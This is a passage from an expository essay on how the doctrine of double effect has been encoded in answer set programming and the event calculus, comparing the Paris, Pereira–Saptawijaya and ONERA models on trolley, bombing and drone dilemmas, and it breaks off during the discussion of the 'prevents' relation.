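# Event calculus and answer set programming encodings of double-effect reasoning

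## Background: double effect, logic programs and the event calculus

The doctrine of double effect is a principle of moral philosophy about actions that have both good and bad effects. It allows an agent to knowingly cause some harms, provided the harm is neither the agent's purpose nor a means to it, and the good at stake is large enough. Philosophers and theologians have applied it to wartime bombing, abortion, self-defence and pain relief that may hasten death.

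Since 2015 a group at LIP6, a computer science laboratory in Paris, has been writing the doctrine as logic programs. A logic program is a list of facts and if-then rules from which software works out what follows. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia set out the first version in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015). They wanted the program, rather than the programmer, to do the moral reasoning, so they separated a description of the world with no ethics in it from a layer of moral rules for judging actions against that description. Whether this works depends on how much moral information the supposedly neutral description contains.

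### The four conditions

Accounts of double effect usually start with Thomas Aquinas, who discussed killing in self-defence in the *Summa Theologica* (II-II, question 64, article 7). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Aquinas observed that a single act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. Someone who fights off an attacker intends to stay alive and does not intend the attacker's death. Aquinas added that a defender who uses more violence than the defence requires acts unlawfully.

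Later Catholic writers turned these remarks into a checklist. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 has four conditions, and an action with a good and a bad effect must meet all of them:

1. The action in itself, leaving its effects aside, is good or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
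4. The agent has a proportionately serious reason for accepting the bad effect.

Berreby and colleagues use the same list but with a simpler fourth condition, which requires the good effect to be at least equivalent to the bad one. This is easier to compute than a "proportionately serious reason" because a program can compare two numbers.

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, wrote that people strictly intend what they aim at, whether as an end or as a means to an end. They do not strictly intend consequences that they foresee but that are neither ends nor means. On this account, a goal is an effect the agent acts to bring about, a means is an effect through which the agent brings about a goal, and a side effect is a foreseen effect that is neither.

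The same harm can be a side effect for one agent and a means for another. In Foot's example, merchants sell cooking oil they know is poisonous because they want the money, and some gravediggers short of work sell the same oil because they want customers. The deaths are a side effect for the merchants, but they are the gravediggers' means of getting new orders. Foot added that both are still murderers. Calling a death a side effect does not excuse it, and earning a living is not nearly a serious enough reason for killing people. The doctrine is only that the distinction between means and side effect sometimes makes a difference.

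Foot gave up the doctrine of double effect in that same article, although Berreby and colleagues name her as its most prominent proponent. She had come to think that she could explain the hard cases better by holding that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them.

### Switch and push

Two cases recur throughout this literature. In the one Berreby and colleagues call *switch*, a train is heading for five workmen on the track. The agent can operate a switch that diverts it onto a side track, which saves the five but kills a person walking there. In *push*, there is no switch, but an onlooker is standing on a bridge over the track. If the agent pushes the onlooker off, the train kills the onlooker, and the collision stops it before it reaches the five. Foot's 1967 article has a tram driver choosing between two tracks but nobody on a bridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia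 of Philosophy credits the familiar form of the pair to Judith Jarvis Thomson, who built on Foot's cases.

The numbers are the same in both stories, so proportion cannot separate them. The condition on the act does not separate them either, at least as Berreby and colleagues read it. They look only at the bare act, and they hold that pushing, unlike lying or stealing, is not wrong in itself. (A reader who thinks that shoving a stranger off a bridge is already wrong could stop here, but then the other conditions would have no work to do.)

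In *switch*, the walker's death contributes nothing to the rescue, because the five would also survive if the side track were empty. In *push*, the train would kill the five if it did not hit the onlooker, so the harm is a means to the rescue. Because agents intend their means, *push* also fails the condition on intention. The doctrine therefore permits *switch* and forbids *push*, and most people give the same answers when researchers ask them.

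Some philosophers, including Thomson in her later work, have argued that a bystander should not turn the trolley at all. Others doubt that double effect explains why *switch* is permissible. Two further difficulties directly affect any attempt to program the doctrine.

One difficulty for the doctrine is the problem of closeness. An agent who pushes the onlooker could say that they only needed a heavy body on the track and that the death was a regrettable side effect. Foot found this sort of excuse ridiculous, as when potholers dynamite a fat man who is blocking their way out of a flooding cave and insist that they only wanted to blow him into small pieces. But she conceded that defenders of the doctrine would struggle to say how close a harm must be to the agent's plan to count as part of it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear solution since.

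The other difficulty is that people may be more willing to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, as Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest. If so, "he intended the death" may already be partly a moral verdict, and using it as a premise for that verdict would be circular. A program that worked out the means from a description of events would avoid this circularity if the description was neutral.

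### Answer set programming

The Paris group writes in answer set programming (ASP). In ASP, the user states what a solution must look like, and a program called a solver searches for one, as Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner explain in their 2009 primer *Answer Set Programming*. To solve a Sudoku, for example, the user writes down only the rules of Sudoku and the numbers already on the grid. The order of the rules in an ASP program makes no difference, whereas reordering the rules in Prolog, an older logic language, can send the program into an endless loop.

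A toy program with three rules is enough to show the parts:

```
performs(switch).
permissible(A) :- performs(A), not impermissible(A).
:- performs(A), impermissible(A).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", with the head of the rule on its left and the body on its right. Words that start with a capital letter, such as `A`, are variables, which the solver first replaces with the names that occur in the program, here only `switch`. The first line is a fact, a rule with no body, and it means that the agent throws the switch. The permission rule makes an action permissible if the agent performs it and the program cannot derive that it is impermissible. The last line is an integrity constraint, a rule with no head, and it rules out any set of conclusions in which the agent performs an impermissible action.

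Here `not` stands for negation as failure. It means that the program cannot derive that the action is wrong, not that anyone has proved the action innocent. ASP also has an ordinary negation, for statements that the program must prove false.

With negation as failure, what a program can derive depends on what it cannot derive. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz's 1988 paper *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* resolves this circularity by guessing a set of conclusions and then checking whether the program supports exactly that set. The check first deletes every rule with a condition `not X` where X is in the guessed set, then deletes the remaining `not` conditions, since the guess makes them true. The resulting program, called the reduct, contains no negation, so it has a single smallest set of conclusions, which can be found by starting from the facts and applying rules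 until nothing new appears. If that set equals the guess, the guess is an answer set, also known as a stable model. Answer set programming is now based on this test.

The guess {`performs(switch)`, `permissible(switch)`} does not contain `impermissible(switch)`, so the `not` condition drops out of the permission rule, leaving `permissible(switch) :- performs(switch)`. This rule and the fact `performs(switch)` yield `permissible(switch)` and nothing more. The fact and the derived atom together equal the guess, and the body of the constraint is false, so the guess is an answer set.

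The guess {`performs(switch)`, `impermissible(switch)`} contradicts the permission rule's `not` condition, so this time the rule is removed. Only the fact remains, and `impermissible(switch)` does not follow from it. An answer set contains only conclusions that some rule supports, so the guess fails even before the constraint is applied.

Suppose a modeller adds a fourth line, the fact `impermissible(switch)`. The program can no longer derive `permissible(switch)`. An extra premise never removes a conclusion in classical logic, and logicians call systems in which it can non-monotonic. With the constraint in place, the enlarged program has no answer set.

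Other programs have several answer sets. The two rules `p :- not q` and `q :- not p` give one answer set containing p and another containing q, and modellers use such rules to represent alternatives. The 2015 program has a rule of this kind (a choice rule) that makes the solver consider one course of events in which the agent pushes and another in which the agent throws the switch. A constraint like the one above then removes any course of events with an impermissible action, leaving only the one with the switch. The choice of ASP matters little, because the rules and facts determine the verdicts and the solver only computes them. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that other logic programming tools could handle the 2015 program, and they wrote that Prolog could in theory run a later version after some syntax changes.

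### The event calculus

A program that judges actions needs to represent their effects over time. For this, the Paris group adopted the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in *A Logic-based Calculus of Events* (1986). Kowalski and Sergot were interested in updating databases and understanding simple stories, not in moral reasoning. In their leading example, Mary becomes a lecturer in May 1970, is promoted to professor in June 1975, and leaves in October 1980. Each event starts or ends a period during which something is true. There is no need to record that Mary was still a lecturer in 1972, because a rank lasts until some event ends it. If the program later receives a record that Mary also left for a while in 1978, it withdraws the conclusion that she was a professor continuously from 1975 to 1980.

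Later versions call a property that can change over time a fluent. In *The Event Calculus Explained*, Murray Shanahan describes the frame problem, which the calculus is meant to overcome. The problem is how to state what actions change without also listing everything they leave unchanged. In Shanahan's example, a person loads a gun, sneezes and shoots. The victim's death does not follow logically unless something establishes that sneezing does not unload guns. The remedy is a default, the law of inertia, under which fluents persist unless there is reason to think otherwise.

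The Paris programs count time in whole numbers. Without some of the bookkeeping, their rules for fluents come to this:

```
holds(F,0)   :- initially(F).
holds(F,T+1) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,F).
holds(F,T+1) :- holds(F,T), not clipped(F,T).
clipped(F,T) :- occurs(E,T), effect(E,neg(F)).
```

A fluent holds at the start if the modeller lists it as initially true, and it holds after any event that has it as an effect. It continues to hold until an event ends, or "clips", it. The expression `neg(F)` stands for the opposite of F. In *push*, the fluent "the onlooker is alive" goes through three time steps as follows.

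| Time | Is the onlooker alive? | What happens at this time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, as an initial fact | The agent pushes the onlooker onto section 2 of the track; the train moves from section 0 to section 1 |
| 1 | Yes, by inertia | The train moves to section 2 |
| 2 | Yes, by inertia | The train hits the onlooker |
| 3 | No, the crash has ended the fluent | Nothing further: the train has stopped |

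The modeller does not need to write a rule saying that the onlooker is still alive after falling onto the track. The program derives this because no event has yet terminated the fluent that represents the onlooker being alive.

In the 2015 program, running along the track puts the train on the next section but does not take it off the previous one, so inertia would leave the train on every section it had passed. Berreby and colleagues therefore mark the train's position as "non-inertial", meaning that it lasts for only one time point.

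### Automatic events and priorities

Kowalski and Sergot's program works from a list of recorded events. This is not enough for a moral dilemma, where the agent makes one choice and wants to know what would happen next. In *push*, the agent chooses only the push, while the train's progress and the collision happen without anyone choosing them.

Berreby and colleagues therefore split events into actions, which occur only if their preconditions hold and the agent chooses to perform them, and automatic events, which occur as soon as their preconditions hold. The train runs whenever it is on a section of track, and a crash occurs whenever the train and a group of people are on the same section. Given these preconditions, the program can start from one choice and derive the events that follow.

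However, automatic events can compete. At time 2 in *push*, the train and the onlooker are both on section 2, so the preconditions hold both for a crash and for the train running on to section 3. The modeller gives the crash priority by hand, so that when both events are possible, the crash happens and blocks the run. The moral analysis depends on this priority. Without it, the train would hit the onlooker and also carry on to section 4, where the five are standing. The push would then save nobody, and the onlooker's death would not be a means to anything.

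In the printed output for *switch*, the train is in two places at time 1. At time 0 the agent throws the switch, which puts the train on the side track, but the train also runs forward along the main track. The five survive because the output lists the run along the main track as blocked. The only priority that the article prints, crash over run, cannot explain this, because there is nobody to crash into on either section at that moment. Presumably the full program also ranks running on the side track above running on the main one. If so, the rescue that justifies throwing the switch depends on a priority that the article doesn't print.

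*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017) keeps automatic events but drops the priority rule. The group's 2018 French article, *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d'évaluation d'actions selon différents principes éthiques*, restores priorities and requires the modeller to choose which event takes priority whenever two incompatible events could happen together. This is meant to make each simulation deterministic, so that one choice leads to one course of events. The 2018 rules also block an event only if a rival with priority occurs, whereas in 2015 the rival only had to be possible.

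Another decision about how to model the crash bears on the problem of closeness. In the 2015 program, a single event stops the train and kills the person in front of it, so an agent cannot use the impact and merely foresee the death. Modelling them as separate events, an impact that stops the train and a death that follows from it, would let the agent make the potholers' excuse. Foot would probably have approved of the single event, but the modeller still makes that choice.

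### Permissible unless shown otherwise

In these programs, negation as failure makes fluents persist and lets moral verdicts stand until something overturns them. Berreby and colleagues liken ethical judgment to everyday generalisation. People assume that a bird can fly until they learn that it is a penguin, and they condemn a theft until they learn about the circumstances. A language in which new information can cancel old conclusions suits both kinds of reasoning.

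It suits the four conditions too. A failure of any one of them is enough to make an action impermissible, so the programmer can write separate rules for the separate ways of failing. An action that triggers none of them goes through. There is no need for a long rule listing everything that has to go right, and a new ground for prohibition is just one more rule. The moral rules of the 2015 program work this way: they derive only that an action is impermissible. (Its printed output does include the line `permissible(switch, 0)`, which would need something like the permission rule in the toy program, but the article does not print one.)

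Berreby and colleagues introduce the doctrine as allowing exceptions to a general prohibition on harmful actions, but their code permits actions by default and uses rules to identify the impermissible ones. The two approaches should agree when the situation is completely described. If the modeller omits a harm, however, that harm cannot trigger a rule, and the program can permit an action that the doctrine would prohibit.

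Kowalski and Sergot had encountered the same weakness in their databases. Suppose the records show that Jack became a professor twice and later left. Something must have ended the first appointment before the second began, but the records contain no such event, and an early version of their rules would have extended the first appointment to Jack's final departure. They repaired the rules, but in the moral case the missing item may be a fact about the world, which no general rule can supply.

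### From written consequences to derived ones

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia used ASP for ethics well before the work on double effect. In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, Ganascia (2007) modelled three philosophical positions on the old question of whether you may lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. The Kantian program tests whether everyone could adopt the same maxim and still have somebody to trust, and requires telling the truth. A program based on Benjamin Constant's reply to Kant lets the duty of truthfulness lapse towards people who do not deserve the truth, and recommends lying.

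The Aristotelian program is the most instructive for understanding later work. It selects an action if it cannot show that the action is unjust, which is the same kind of default as "permissible unless shown impermissible". It compares actions by their worst consequences, but Ganascia wrote both the consequences and their ranking by hand, including the rule that telling the truth leads to murder. If lying and murder are both marked as bad but not ranked against each other, the speaker tells the truth in half of the answer sets and lies in the other half. Adding one line that ranks a lie as better than a murder removes every answer set in which the speaker tells the truth. Ganascia pointed out that the program does not justify this preference.

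The 2015 program derives the link between an action and its consequences, which previously had to be written by hand. The modeller describes the separate events, and the program works out the chain from the push to the collision to the survival of the five. The modeller must still write the domain description, which specifies which events exist, what each one requires and brings about, which events take priority, and what is true at the start. None of these entries refers to an intention or a means, but giving crashes priority over runs and treating the impact and the death as one event both affect what can count as a means in *push*. We should therefore ask, for each program, what a person must write by hand before the program can classify an effect as a means.

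## Two systems in which intention or causation is written in by hand

Pereira and Saptawijaya programmed double effect before Berreby and colleagues did. Their 2007 paper, *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, presents logic programs for six trolley cases, including *switch* and *push*. The programs give the same verdicts as most people, but their rules directly state whether a killing is intentional. In a later model from ONERA, the French aerospace research centre, the modeller writes down which harms bring about which benefits. Both systems therefore rely on labels, which are hand-written entries that can affect a moral verdict.

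### Intentional killing as an entry in the program

Pereira and Saptawijaya used ACORDA, a system for "prospective" logic programming. The modeller lists the decisions open to the agent, and ACORDA tries out each one, works out its consequences as a stable model and then compares the results. In every trolley case, one decision is to watch while the train kills the five. In *switch*, the other is to throw the switch. This redirects the train, and one person dies if there is a human on the side track. The program has a rule for each of these steps and another for how the story ends (`<-` means "if"):

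```
end(save_men,ni_kill(N)) <- redirect_train, kill(N).
```

The five survive, and `ni_kill(N)` means that N people die but that nobody kills them intentionally. In *push*, whatever the agent shoves lands on the track, where it stops the train if it is heavy. If it is human, one person dies. The rule for the ending is:

```
end(save_men,i_kill(N)) <- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
```

This time the ending contains `i_kill`, for intentional killing. A companion rule puts `ni_kill` in the ending if the agent pushes an inanimate object, such as a rock.

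The doctrine itself takes up very little space. Two lines rule out intentional killing:

```
intentional_killing <- end(save_men,i_kill(Y)).
falsum <- intentional_killing.
```

The second line is an integrity constraint, with `falsum` standing for a contradiction. A separate preference rule then compares the remaining decisions by the number of deaths.

In *switch*, the constraint removes nothing, and the program selects one death over five. In *push*, the constraint removes the push before the program counts any deaths, which leaves only watching. If there is also a rock on the bridge, the program recommends pushing the rock. If equally many people would die under either decision, it recommends watching, although the fourth condition, as Berreby and colleagues state it, would allow the agent to act.

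### The Paris objection

Berreby and colleagues quoted these rules in 2015 and objected that the modeller has written the answer into the program. The program finds `i_kill` in the description of the ending and applies a ban to it, without inferring that the agent is using the onlooker's death. They also complained that the modeller states the link between an action and its moral result instead of letting the program infer it, and that every new case needs a new program, even a case that has a lot in common with an old one.

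They are right about the label. If the modeller changes `i_kill` to `ni_kill` in the rule for *push*, the constraint no longer applies, and the program recommends pushing the onlooker because one death is fewer than five.

The complaint about new programs is only partly fair. Pereira and Saptawijaya did model each case separately, but the 2009 journal version of *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* includes the code for all six cases, and five of them use nearly the same pair of labelling rules. The rules label a killing intentional if a human stops or slows the train, and unintentional if an inanimate object does. In one of these cases, a rock on a side track slows the train, and a man who happens to be standing in front of the rock dies. The rules correctly label his death unintentional.

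The modellers' rough test for means was whether a human body stopped the train. Berreby and colleagues claimed that nothing in the conditions `human(X), stopTrain(X), kill(N)` indicates whether the killing is intentional. However, the shared variable `X` requires the human to be what stops the train, which is more or less what makes the death a means in *push*.

The test is still crude, because the rule counts deaths without identifying who died. If a man in protective armour stopped the train and survived, while flying debris killed a passer-by, the rule would class the passer-by's death as intentional. The rule is also specific to trains, so it could not be used for a bombing. *switch* has no test at all, because its ending contains `ni_kill` from the start.

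Pereira and Saptawijaya had to change the preference rule for a variant in which either a man or a rock is next to the agent and the program considers both possibilities. The usual rule would discard the option of watching in the situation with the man, because pushing the rock in the other situation has a better result. They replaced it with a rule that discards watching only if a rock is nearby, which is too specific to transfer to many other dilemmas.

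Berreby and colleagues added in 2017 that programs of this type cannot compare ethical theories. The 2009 article does compare two, although this requires more labels. Its second principle is Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about a harm from acting *because* the harm will occur. In Kamm's example, a side track loops back towards the five, and a man's body on the loop would stop the trolley. Double effect forbids diverting the trolley, since hitting the man is a means to the rescue. Triple effect permits it if the man is already there, but not if the agent has to push him onto the loop. In the program, these outcomes are `standing_hitting` and `placing_hitting`, and a rule classes only `placing_hitting` as intentional killing.

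In *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, a later summary of their work, Saptawijaya and Pereira acknowledged that the definition of intentional killing depends on the rules of each case and on which doctrine the modeller wants to uphold.

The same summary describes a program that infers intention from evidence. A jury knows that a man fell from the bridge and died, but nobody saw the agent push him. The probability of an intentional push depends on whether the agent was running and whether the bridge was slippery, and a guilty verdict requires a probability of 0.95. The program infers only whether the push was deliberate, which everyone accepts in the standard *push* case. The dispute there is over whether the agent also intended the death.

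### Testing for means with a counterfactual

Pereira and Saptawijaya later removed the need for the `i_kill` label. *Conterfactual in Critical Morality*, a short summary published in September 2015, describes their new test, which is whether the good effect would still have occurred without the bad effect. If not, the bad effect is a means and the action is impermissible. Otherwise, the bad effect is a side effect. The summary came out two months before the Paris group presented its objection, so it was not written as a reply.

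Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, apply the test to a standard pair of military cases. A terror bomber kills civilians in order to frighten the enemy into ending the war. With the abbreviations spelled out, the program is:

```
war_ends <- enemy_terrorised.
enemy_terrorised <- civilians_killed.
civilians_killed <- civilian_target_bombed.
civilian_target_bombed <- terror_bombing.
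```

A tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that the attack will kill the same number of civilians nearby:

```
war_ends <- military_target_bombed.
military_target_bombed <- tactical_bombing.
civilians_killed <- tactical_bombing.
```

The evaluation has three steps, which Pereira and Saptawijaya adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of counterfactuals, leaving out the probabilities:

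1. The program looks for a decision that explains what happened, namely that civilians died and the war ended. In the first case it finds terror bombing, and in the second tactical bombing.
2. It makes `civilians_killed` false by switching off the rule that produces it, and leaves all the other rules as they were.
3. It recalculates the outcome and checks whether the war still ends.

In the terror bomber's case, there would be no terror without the deaths and the war would go on, so the deaths are a means and the bombing is impermissible. In the tactical bomber's case, the war would still end without the deaths, because its end depends only on the military target. The deaths are therefore a side effect, and the bombing is permissible.

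This largely answers the Paris objection, because no entry classes a killing as intentional and the same question works for both the bombing and trolley cases. Pereira and Saptawijaya note that a constraint against impermissible actions only works if the modeller describes the case in enough detail for it to apply, and that the counterfactual test avoids this problem. They use a separate program for each bombing, but say this is only for clarity and that the two programs could be combined.

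They also ran the test on the loop track, where it forbids diverting the trolley because the five would die if the trolley did not hit the man. It is less clear that this matches popular opinion. The 2007 article lists the case as one that most people judge impermissible, but the article on counterfactuals cites a study in which 56% of respondents thought diverting the trolley was permissible.

The modeller must still supply the goal, the harm and the causal rules, and the verdict is very sensitive to the causal rules. Suppose the second line of the terror-bombing program were `enemy_terrorised <- civilian_target_bombed`, so that the bombing itself frightens the enemy, rather than the deaths. The war would then end even without the deaths, and the test would class them as a side effect. The problem of closeness arises again here, because a terror bomber could claim to need only the explosions.

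The test detects harms that the good effect depends on, so it can also miss a harm used as a means when the good effect has a backup cause. In an example from the same article, lightning starts a fire in a dry forest. If someone's barbecue would have started a fire anyway, the fire doesn't depend on the lightning, even though the lightning caused it. Similarly, if a naval blockade was about to end the war anyway, peace wouldn't depend on the terror bomber's killings. The test would then class them as a side effect, even though the bomber's plan was the same.

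### The ONERA model

In *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas* (2016), Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier of ONERA in Toulouse present a model written as mathematical definitions, not as a logic program. The model is meant to let an autonomous machine judge its possible decisions by several ethical theories and explain the results to a human operator. Their *Embedded ethics* (2018) revises the model and applies it to a dilemma about a military drone.

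The basic elements are these:

- A *fact* is a variable with two opposed values, such as "five people are alive" and "five people are dead". A state of the world is a list of facts.
- A *decision* is a choice to do something or to do nothing. Each decision leads to an *event*, which turns the current state of the world into a new one.
- Facts in the new state can be *positive* or *negative*, depending on whether they are beneficial or undesirable from the agent's point of view.
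- The decision itself is good, neutral or bad, whatever its consequences.

Bonnemains and colleagues point out that their facts resemble the fluents of the event calculus. However, their model goes from the event to the final state in a single step. It has no intermediate times at which the train reaches the onlooker and stops, so it has no chain of events from which to work out the means.

An action satisfies double effect in this model if it meets three conditions:

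1. The decision is good or neutral.
2. No negative fact leads to a positive fact.
3. The negative facts are proportionate to the positive facts.

For the second condition, the model uses the notation *p* ⊢ F*q*, which means that *p* brings about *q* in all possible futures. F is the temporal logic operator "eventually". In *push*, the modeller writes by hand that the fat man's death brings about the survival of the five, and no rule in the model derives this. The 2016 article explains this entry by saying that the five are alive because the man is pushed, but that makes the push the cause of the rescue, while the entry gives the death as the cause.

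The model has no separate condition on intention. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that the agent never wants a negative fact to occur, on the grounds that nobody would design it to be evil. This rules out harm as a goal, so the only intended harm the model has to check for is harm used as a means.

*Switch* passes all three conditions. *Push* fails two, one because of the causal entry and the other because Bonnemains and colleagues class pushing as a bad decision in itself, which the Paris group does not. *Push* would therefore still fail if the causal entry were deleted. Doing nothing also fails, because five deaths are out of proportion to one survival. An agent that used only this version of double effect would have no acceptable option in *push*, whereas Pereira and Saptawijaya's program allows doing nothing.

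The model's treatment of proportion is more elaborate than in the other systems. Bonnemains and colleagues criticised the 2015 Paris program for basing proportion only on the number of lives saved. In their own model, the modeller states which individual negative facts are proportionate to which positive ones. To compare whole sets of facts, they offer two criteria:

- *Each for one*: every negative fact is proportionate to at least one positive fact.
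- *One for each*: for every positive fact, there is at least one negative fact proportionate to it.

The 2016 article illustrates the difference with Sam, who is thinking of stealing a candy. Sam considers the guilt, but not the punishment, proportionate to having the candy. The theft fails each-for-one because of the punishment, but passes one-for-each because the guilt is proportionate to the only benefit. Adding harms can never make an action fail one-for-each, which is odd for a test of proportion.

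### The drone dilemma

In *Embedded ethics*, an allied drone has orders to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens a strategic ammunition factory. Before the drone can do so, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which would save the civilians but destroy the drone and leave the factory under threat. Or it can destroy the launcher, but then the missile will harm the civilians.

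Bonnemains and colleagues class both decisions as good in themselves. They also assume that each of the three losses from intercepting the missile is proportionate to the civilians' safety, and that harm to the civilians is proportionate to the safety of the factory. The conditions then give these results:

| | Intercept the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Positive facts | Civilians safe | Drone undamaged, goal reached, factory safe |
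| Negative facts | Drone destroyed, goal not reached, factory threatened | Civilians harmed |
| Decision good or neutral? | Yes | Yes |
| No harm used as a means? | No: the drone's destruction saves the civilians | Yes |
| Proportionate, each for one? | Yes | Yes |
| Proportionate, one for each? | Yes | No: harm to civilians is not proportionate to an undamaged drone |
| Verdict | Unacceptable | Acceptable or unacceptable, depending on the criterion |

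Double effect forbids the drone to sacrifice itself for the civilians, but may allow it to let the missile hit them. The utilitarian part of the model gives the opposite answer if the modeller ranks human lives above goods, and no answer without that ranking. Bonnemains and colleagues concluded that double effect forbids self-sacrifice, and asked whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at risk.

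The doctrine itself probably does not rule out the interception. Its defenders usually say that a soldier who falls on a grenade intends to shield others and merely foresees dying. Similarly, the civilians are safe because the missile hits the drone and not the shed, and an indestructible drone would protect them just as well. If the modeller wrote that the interception causes both the civilians' safety and the loss of the drone, Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test would class the loss as a side effect. In the ONERA model, intercepting the missile becomes acceptable if the modeller deletes the causal entry or stops counting the loss of the drone as a negative fact.

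The verdict on destroying the launcher is just as easy to change, because listing extra benefits makes the decision harder to justify. It fails the one-for-each criterion because the listed benefits include the drone's survival and the completion of its mission, and harm to civilians is not proportionate to either. If the factory's safety were the only benefit listed, the decision would pass both criteria.

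Bonnemains and colleagues discuss the subjectivity of their model at length, and they argue that one advantage of formalising ethics is that it shows where the subjective choices are. They name the following:

- People choose and calibrate the sensors, interpret the data and select which facts are relevant.
- Whether a fact is positive or negative can change with the circumstances, particularly in war.
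- Ranking human lives above goods means that any fact about lives outweighs any fact about goods, however small the one and large the other.
- Whether a decision is good or bad in itself can depend on context. Reporting a criminal is not the same as reporting someone in 1945.
- Proportion depends on common sense and personal convictions, and different criteria for comparing sets of facts can give different answers.
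- There is no consensus on how to interpret the ethical theories themselves.

This list is unusually frank, but it omits the relation ⊢, which is the only reason the drone is not permitted to save the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues treat "the drone's destruction saves the civilians" as part of the situation's description, although another, equally reasonable description would reverse the verdict.

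### What the modeller has to state

The systems differ in how much they leave to the modeller:

| | Trolley programs (2007) | Counterfactual test | ONERA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of a decision | Derived from rules for the scenario | Derived from rules for the scenario | Stated directly |
| Goal | Written into the ending | Named in the question | Not represented |
| Harm | Number of deaths | Named in the question | Listed as negative facts |
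| Means or side effect | Written into the ending by a labelling rule | Derived from the causal rules | Stated as a relation between two facts |
| Proportion | Comparison of deaths | Not tested | Stated fact by fact, plus a criterion for sets |
| Nature of the act | Not tested | Not tested | Stated as good, neutral or bad |

The ONERA model covers the most conditions, but to do so it requires the modeller to supply the most moral judgments. On the question of means, its causal entry works much like `i_kill`. The modeller supplies the classification, and the formal rules apply a ban to it. However, the entry concerns causation rather than intention, so people who disagree about it can argue about what causes what.

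Of the three, only the counterfactual test derives the classification from an account of how the harm and the benefit come about. Its causal rules are also easier to challenge than a label. For terror bombing to pass the test, a modeller has to claim that the enemy would surrender even if the bombs killed nobody, which a historian could dispute.

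## The 2015 trolley program: means read from the causal chain

Berreby and colleagues put both trolley cases into a single scenario, where the agent can use either the bridge or the switch and the program evaluates both actions with the same rules. Like Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual test, the program works out whether a harm is a means from a description of what happens. It follows the chain of events from the action to the harm and then looks at what the harm leads to, whereas the counterfactual test removes the harm and checks whether the good effect remains.

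### The railway

The domain description contains four kinds of event:

| Event | Kind | Preconditions | Direct effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| `push(G,B)` | Action | Group G is on the bridge | G is on track section B |
| `switch` | Action | The train is on main section 0 | The train is on side section 0 and no longer on main section 0 |
| `run(train,B)` | Automatic | The train is on section B | The train is on the next section |
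| `crash(G,B)` | Automatic | The train and group G are both on section B | The train is no longer on B; G is no longer alive |

At the start, everyone is alive and the train is on section 0 of the main track. The five workmen are on section 4 of the same track, the walker is on section 3 of the side track, and the onlooker is on the bridge. Crashes have priority over runs, so the train stops when it hits somebody.

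Almost none of this concerns ethics, except that the program refers to people in numbered groups. The five workmen form one group, and the walker and the onlooker are each a group of one. Berreby and colleagues introduced the groups because the condition on proportion compares numbers.

Neither action has a death among its direct effects. The switch only moves the train, and the push only moves the onlooker. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), a later article from the Paris group, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues argue that modellers should always describe the trolley problem this way. If the walker's death were a direct effect of pulling the lever, pulling it would count as bad in itself, much like shooting someone, only because of how the modeller had described it. They were criticising other people's programs, but the 2015 program is just as sensitive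 to this choice. Adding the walker's death to the direct effects of `switch` alone would make the program forbid the switch.

### What an event causes

With the variables spelled out and some conditions reordered, the rules that Berreby and colleagues give for causation are:

```
consequence(Event,Fluent) :- occurs(Event,T), effect(Event,Fluent), holds(Fluent,T+1).
consequence(Fluent,Event) :- holds(Fluent,T), precondition(Fluent,Event), occurs(Event,T).
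consequence(X,Z) :- consequence(X,Y), consequence(Y,Z).
consequence(X,X) :- occurs(X,T).
```

An event causes a fluent if the event occurs, the modeller has listed the fluent as one of its effects, and the fluent holds at the next time point. A fluent causes an event if it is a precondition of the event and holds when the event occurs. Causation also carries through chains of these links. In *push*, the push puts the onlooker on section 2, and the onlooker's being there is a precondition of the crash, which kills the onlooker. The program therefore derives that the crash is a consequence of the push.

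The last rule makes every event a consequence of itself. (A similar rule does the same for fluents.) This is only meant to keep other rules short, but it affects some verdicts.

Berreby and colleagues avoided a counterfactual definition of causation because it can miss a cause when a backup would have produced the same effect. In their example, Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have broken it if she hadn't, but Suzy's throw is clearly the cause. The rules for `consequence` give this answer because they use only what occurred. Under these rules, a terror bomber's killings would also count as a cause of peace even if a naval blockade was about to end the war anyway, a case that Pereira and Saptawijaya's test gets wrong.

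*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes the avoidance of counterfactuals as the main difference between the two programs. This is accurate for causation, but prevention is more complicated.

### What an event prevents

The good effect in both trolley cases is that the train does not hit the workmen. This crash never occurs, so it cannot be a consequence of anything. Berreby and colleagues considered simulating the scenario with and without the action and comparing the results, but this would have required processing the answer sets after the solver had finished. Instead, they wrote a relation called `prevents`, which uses general information about what can lead to what. For example, a train on section 2 can run to section 3, whether or not it does so on this occasion.

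An event prevents another event, such as a crash, if three conditions hold:

1. It ends a fluent that the crash needs, or an earlier fluent that could have led to one.
2. The crash is not missing any other precondition.
3. The crash never occurs.

In *push*, hitting the onlooker ends the fluent "the train is on section 2". The train could have gone from section 2 to section 4, where the workmen are standing, so the collision with the onlooker prevents the collision with the workmen. If there were no workmen on the track, the second condition would fail, and the program would not derive that anyone had been saved.

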